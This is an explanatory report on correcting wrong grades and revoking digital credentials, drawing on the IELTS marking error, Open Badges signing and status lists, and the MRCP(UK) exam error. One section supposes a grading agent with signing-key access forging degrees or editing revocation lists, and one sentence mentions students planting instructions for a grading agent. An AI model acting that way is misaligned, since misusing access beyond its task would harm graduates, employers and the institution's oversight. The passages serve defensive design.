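Ofqual's *Notice of a Monetary Penalty in respect of Cambridge English* (2026) explains how Cambridge English issued wrong results for two years in IELTS, an English test that universities, employers and immigration authorities use around the world. A rule-based program, not an AI agent, marked the listening and reading papers by comparing answers with a fixed key. A data transfer fault put some answer keys in the wrong order, and the program also rejected some correct answers because they contained an accented letter.

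| August 2023 to September 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Tests processed | 7,786,614 |
| Tests with a wrong mark | 93,865 |
| Tests with a wrong result | 63,216 |
| People with a wrong result | 62,794 |
| Overall scores later raised | 20,602 |
| Overall scores later lowered | 1,115 |

About 1.2% of the IELTS tests had a wrong mark, so a random check of 299 would have had a 97% chance of including one. Cambridge English noticed the problem only in September 2025, when it fixed its error monitoring. It told Ofqual on 8 September but did not email the people affected until 12 and 13 November and 5 December. The affected period began on 24 August 2023, according to IELTS's *Ofqual enforcement action* (2026), so some people had a wrong score for more than two years.

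Between those dates, Cambridge English had to decide what to do about scores that were too high. On 26 September it planned to raise every score that was too low but lower only some of those that were too high. Ofqual objected that the default is to correct every error, and on 22 October Cambridge English agreed. A university can avoid a similar delay by setting its correction policy before an error occurs.

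Everyone affected could choose a refund or a free resit. Those who had already paid to retake one part of the test or have a score checked because of a wrong result got that money back. Of 270 complaints, 19 were about missed opportunities, according to Ofqual, and two of those led to compensation. Cambridge English spent more than £6 million putting things right, about seven times its £875,000 fine.

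The known harm to people who had used their scores is small. Immigration authorities and Cambridge English identified four cases in which a wrong result affected visa eligibility, and all four test takers later resat the test and met the requirement. Ofqual saw no evidence of serious harm from other organizations' use of the results, but warned that the extent of that use "cannot be fully verified". An applicant rejected by a university in 2023 over half a point may never have connected the rejection to a wrong result.

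Recipients also had to act on the corrections. Tuoi Tre News' *IELTS adjusts scores for multiple test-takers in Vietnam* reported that an old results form became invalid once IELTS issued the new one. According to Vietnam Insiders, several Vietnamese universities began reviewing admissions and graduation cases.

### How a university signs and revokes a digital credential

Digital credentials should make corrections easier, because anyone who is sent one can check online whether it is still valid. 1EdTech, which also publishes the LTI standard, has a standard for such credentials called Open Badges 3.0. Its *Open Badges Specification* (2024) aligns Open Badges with Verifiable Credentials, a more general standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C).

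The credential is a small file that names the issuer, the recipient and the achievement. To sign it, the university's software calculates a short code from the contents and, in effect, encrypts it with a private key that only the university should have. The signature goes into the file along with a pointer to the matching public key, which anyone can read. If a graduate changes "second class" to "first class", the contents no longer match the signature.

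1EdTech's *Open Badges Specification Conformance and Certification Guide* defines verification as evaluating whether a credential is "an authentic and timely statement of the issuer". An employer's software makes three checks:

1. The file follows the standard's format.
2. The signature matches the contents and the issuer's public key.
3. The credential's status is still good, if the credential has a status entry.

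The employer also has to confirm that the public key belongs to the university, since anyone can create a key in the university's name.

W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2024) describes the Bitstring Status List, a long published row of zeros and ones that shows whether credentials have been revoked or suspended. Each credential has its own position in the list. If a degree is at position 40,512, the university revokes it by changing the zero there to a one. An employer's software downloads the whole list, so the university doesn't learn which graduate the employer is checking. The standard separates suspension, which the university can lift, from revocation, which is meant to be permanent.

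Nobody can edit a signed credential without breaking the signature. To correct one, the university revokes it and issues another. Revocation works only if the original had a status entry, which is optional, so a university should require one in everything it signs. Revocation also doesn't alert anyone, so an employer who checked a degree in June and never checks again won't see that the university revoked it in November. A printed copy can't show whether the credential has been revoked.

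### Genuine documents with false contents

If an agent enters a false grade and the university then signs a credential based on it, all of these checks will succeed.

In January 2023, US federal authorities announced charges against 25 people over a scheme that sold more than 7,600 false diplomas and transcripts from three Florida nursing schools. Buyers used them to qualify for the national licensing exam without completing the training. Roughly a third passed, and many of them got licences and jobs. Because the schools were real, a board that checked only whether the school existed and had approval would have found nothing wrong.

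Officials said at the time that they knew of no patients whom these nurses had harmed. But licensing boards and employers in several states had to work out who had really trained, and honest graduates of the same schools came under suspicion. People ran the scheme by selling documents, and no AI agents were involved. It is relevant here because about a third of the buyers still passed the licensing exam, which was a second, independent check. Many employers who rely on a degree have no second check.

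### If an agent can use the signing key

An agent with access to the key that signs credentials could do more damage than one that can change grades, because it could sign a degree for someone who never enrolled, without first entering a false grade. The degree would pass an employer's checks, and an audit of the student information system (SIS) would find no wrong entry. This is an inference from how signatures work, not from a known incident.

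Recovery is harder if someone has copied the signing key. If the agent could only ask a separate signing service to use the key, the service's log should show what it signed. Staff can compare that log with the list of approved degrees and revoke any credential that isn't on it. Someone with a copy of the key can sign false degrees on their own computer, so the university will have no log of them and can't revoke the ones it doesn't know about.

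If a thief steals a university's private signing key, the university has to withdraw the matching public key, which also stops its genuine credentials from verifying. If it has signed 40,000 degrees with the stolen key, it may have to reissue all of them. Accepting only credentials dated before the theft wouldn't solve the problem, because the thief can backdate forgeries. A separately stored register of every credential the university has issued would at least let an employer check whether a particular one is real.

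An agent shouldn't have the signing key or be able to request signatures freely. A safer signing service accepts only a student number, looks up the degree in the student information system, confirms that a named registrar has approved it, and builds the credential itself. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the status list, because it could then make every graduate's degree appear revoked, or make a degree revoked for fraud appear valid.

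### The correction procedure

When staff find a wrong grade that an agent entered, they should work through these steps:

1. **Suspend the agent and save the evidence.** Copy the logs, prompts and current grades before anyone corrects them.
2. **Find every affected change.** Search for everything the agent did with the same model version, prompt, rubric or batch, including grades nobody has complained about.
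3. **Establish the right grade.** If the agent overwrote a correct grade, the log contains the old value. If the agent was the only marker, a person has to mark the work.
4. **Recalculate what depends on it.** This includes the course total, grade average, academic standing, financial aid, honours and degree requirements.
5. **Tell the students.** Raise grades that were too low immediately. If a grade was too high, give the student a chance to respond before changing it.
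6. **Correct the documents.** Issue new transcripts, and revoke and replace digital credentials.
7. **Tell the recipients.** Send the corrected document to everyone who received the wrong one, and explain who made the mistake.

Staff should correct individual entries rather than restore the whole database from a backup, which would also erase legitimate changes made since the backup. They should keep the wrong values in the log so that the institution can later explain why two transcripts differ.

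Step 5 comes before recipients are notified because the institution may be wrong about the error, and because a student shouldn't learn from an employer that a degree is in doubt. In the US, the institution may also need the student's consent to send an employer the new grade. The transcript order form could ask for consent to send corrections to the same recipient.

### One wrong grade that led to a degree

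In this invented example, an agent enters final exam scores for a required three-credit statistics course and swaps two students' results. The exam and the coursework each count for half of the course grade. Both students graduate in May with 120 credits, and an auditor finds the swap in November.

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Coursework | 62 | 80 |
| Exam score recorded | 86 | 46 |
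| Exam score earned | 46 | 86 |
| Course grade recorded | 74, a C | 63, a D |
| Course grade earned | 54, an F | 83, a B |
| Grade average recorded | 2.49 | 3.47 |
| Correct grade average | 2.44 | 3.52 |

The registrar suspends the agent and saves its logs. Staff then compare every exam in the batch with its recorded score. The auditor had noticed only the error in Student A's score, but staff find that Student B's is also wrong.

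The extra two grade points in a three-credit course add 0.05 to Student B's average (6 divided by 120), which takes it over the university's 3.50 threshold for honours. The university corrects the grade that day, revokes the old digital diploma and issues one with honours. It sends new transcripts to the two graduate schools that received the old one. If one of them rejected Student B, the university can ask it to reconsider, though the place may already have been filled.

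After the correction, Student A has failed a required course and has 117 credits instead of 120, so the student qualified for the degree only because of the wrong grade. A program that recalculated only averages would miss this, because the average falls by only 0.05 and stays well above the 2.00 needed to graduate.

The university tells Student A what happened and gives the student a copy of the exam. An instructor who hasn't seen either score re-marks it and gives it 48. The course total becomes 55, which is still a fail. The university must now decide whether Student A keeps the degree. Until it does, it leaves the diploma valid and doesn't contact the student's employer.

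### A fair appeal

The university told Student A about the error, but most students have to find errors themselves, and they can't do that well without knowing how the institution reached the grade. Each grade should come with a note on whether an agent suggested or entered it and whether a person read the work. Students should also be able to see the marked work, the rubric, the points for each criterion and the agent's stated reasons.

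The appeal should begin with a fresh mark by a person who doesn't know the agent's score. For A-levels in England, Ofqual's *GCE Qualification Level Guidance* instead has reviewers look for a marking error and leave a mark alone if an examiner could reasonably have given it. That makes sense when an examiner marked the work the first time, because a fresh mark would give students who appealed a second chance at a generous marker. But if only an agent has marked the work, there is no examiner's judgement to protect.

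Students need a deadline for appealing a correction, and universities need one for deciding the appeal. JCQ's *Post results*, from the council that represents the UK's main exam boards, gives 18 February 2027 as the last day to request a review for the November 2026 GCSE exams. The boards refuse late requests, but if they issue results late, they extend the deadline by the same period. A university could similarly count the appeal period from the day it tells a student about a correction, even if the original grade is two years old. It might allow the student 20 working days to appeal and then decide within 15, or within three if a job, a course place or a visa depends on the result.

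Students may not appeal if they could end up with a lower grade. When teachers set grades in the UK in 2021, students who requested a review had consented to that possibility (JCQ, 2021). The version of Ofqual's rules published in 2020 requires English exam boards to correct any wrong result they discover through an appeal. A university outside those rules could promise not to lower a grade after an appeal against an agent's unreviewed mark. Some grades would stay too high, but more students would report errors.

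A successful appeal may be of little use if the student has already lost a job, a place on a course or a visa. After a 2014 documentary exposed cheating on another English test, TOEIC, the UK Home Office took action against more than 50,000 people. PoliticsHome reported that the courts had since heard 12,500 appeals, of which 40% succeeded. The Justice Gap, citing The Guardian, reported that about 2,500 students were forcibly removed and another 7,200 left after warnings. These cases concerned alleged cheating, and people with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal. Even so, so many appeals succeeded that the authorities should not have treated the accusations as settled.

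During an appeal, the institution should keep the student enrolled, keep paying any aid it lawfully can, and leave credentials valid. The exception is a credential that lets someone do dangerous work. If a nursing student may have failed a drug-dosage exam, the university should promptly tell the licensing board, which can decide whether supervision is enough in the meantime.

### When a student has innocently benefited

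In February 2025, 222 doctors in the UK learned that they had failed an exam they thought they had passed 17 months earlier. The exam was part of the MRCP(UK), a diploma for doctors training as physicians. *Independent Review of the Federation of Royal Colleges of Physicians 2023 Assessment* (McLachlan, 2025) traces the error, which did not involve an AI agent, to a member of staff who forgot to remove placeholder answers from a data file. As a result, about 80% of the questions had two answers that counted as correct. The error also raised the pass mark slightly, so 61 other candidates wrongly failed.

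The Federation of the Royal Colleges of Physicians, which runs the exam, refused to let the 222 keep their passes. Its *MRCP(UK) Part 2 2023/03 Diet results issue update* (2025) stated that the doctors weren't at fault but still had to pass the exam to get the diploma. Doctors already in higher specialty training could stay in their posts, but those applying for it had to withdraw. The Federation offered the affected doctors two free attempts, up to £500 for preparation courses, and the removal of the failed attempt from their records (*Supporting Doctors affected by the 2023 MRCP(UK) Part 2 examination issue*).

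The main reason to correct a grade that is too high is its effect on other people. Patients and employers rely on the qualification as evidence that its holder met the usual standard. Other candidates got the same score in a different sitting and failed, and some may have lost a training post to a doctor who hadn't really passed. McLachlan reports that concern about legal claims from such candidates came up when officials decided to withdraw the applicants. Institutions would also have less reason to find errors quickly if they let them stand whenever a correction would harm a student.

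The doctors' experience is the best argument on the other side. Many had booked the next sitting in case they failed, then cancelled it when they were told they had passed. By the time they learned they had failed, they had stopped studying for the exam and had moved house, had children or started other degrees, so a resit didn't put them back where they would have been in 2023. Some needed medication or time off work. Singh and Sharma (2026) called the harm irreversible and demanded financial compensation in *UKRDC response to publication of review into MRCP(UK) Part 2 written examination*, written on behalf of the British Medical Association's resident doctors. They also reported that training posts supposedly held for affected doctors had not been available, so many had to relocate.

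Exam boards and schools have some discretion over whether to correct a released grade. Outside appeals, Ofqual's rules require an exam board to consider whether correcting a result is appropriate, and Ofqual's *Decisions on New Statutory Guidance to support the General Conditions of Recognition* (2016) rejected a single approach for every case. JCQ's 2021 guidance favoured correction in most cases, but let schools consider leaving a grade unchanged if the error was minor and the student had already relied on the grade. This exception excluded students who had cheated, and it should also exclude anyone who planted instructions for a grading agent.

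McLachlan proposes making the remedy depend on the delay. If the examining body finds the error within about a year, the candidate should retake the exam. Between one and three years, the candidate should still have to meet the required standard, but could show this in another way, such as by taking the exam in parts. After three years, a review of the doctor's actual practice should replace the exam. McLachlan admits that any such time limits are somewhat arbitrary, but they put some of the burden of a late discovery on the institution that caused it.

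Whether to correct a grade should depend on the kind of error as well as the delay. If an agent gave an essay 62 and a person later gives it 59, both marks may be reasonable, and the university has little reason to lower the grade. It has more reason to correct swapped scores, because those grades were never judgements of the students' own work. The decision should also depend on what the grade is used for, since a slightly inflated mark in an old history course affects few people, while a student who wrongly passed drug dosage could injure someone.

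US universities can revoke a degree they awarded by mistake, but they don't have to do so straight away. In *Waliga v. Board of Trustees of Kent State University* (1986), the Ohio Supreme Court accepted error as well as fraud as a possible ground for revocation, provided the graduate gets a fair hearing.

The statistics error was clear, and the auditor found it after six months, so Student A should have to pass the course. The university could offer two free attempts at the exam over the next year, with tutoring, and leave the degree in place meanwhile. If Student A passes, the new grade replaces the C and the degree stands. If not, the university revokes the degree, keeps the 117 credits on the record, and lets the student finish the missing course later for free. The university should then write to the employer and state plainly that it made the mistake.
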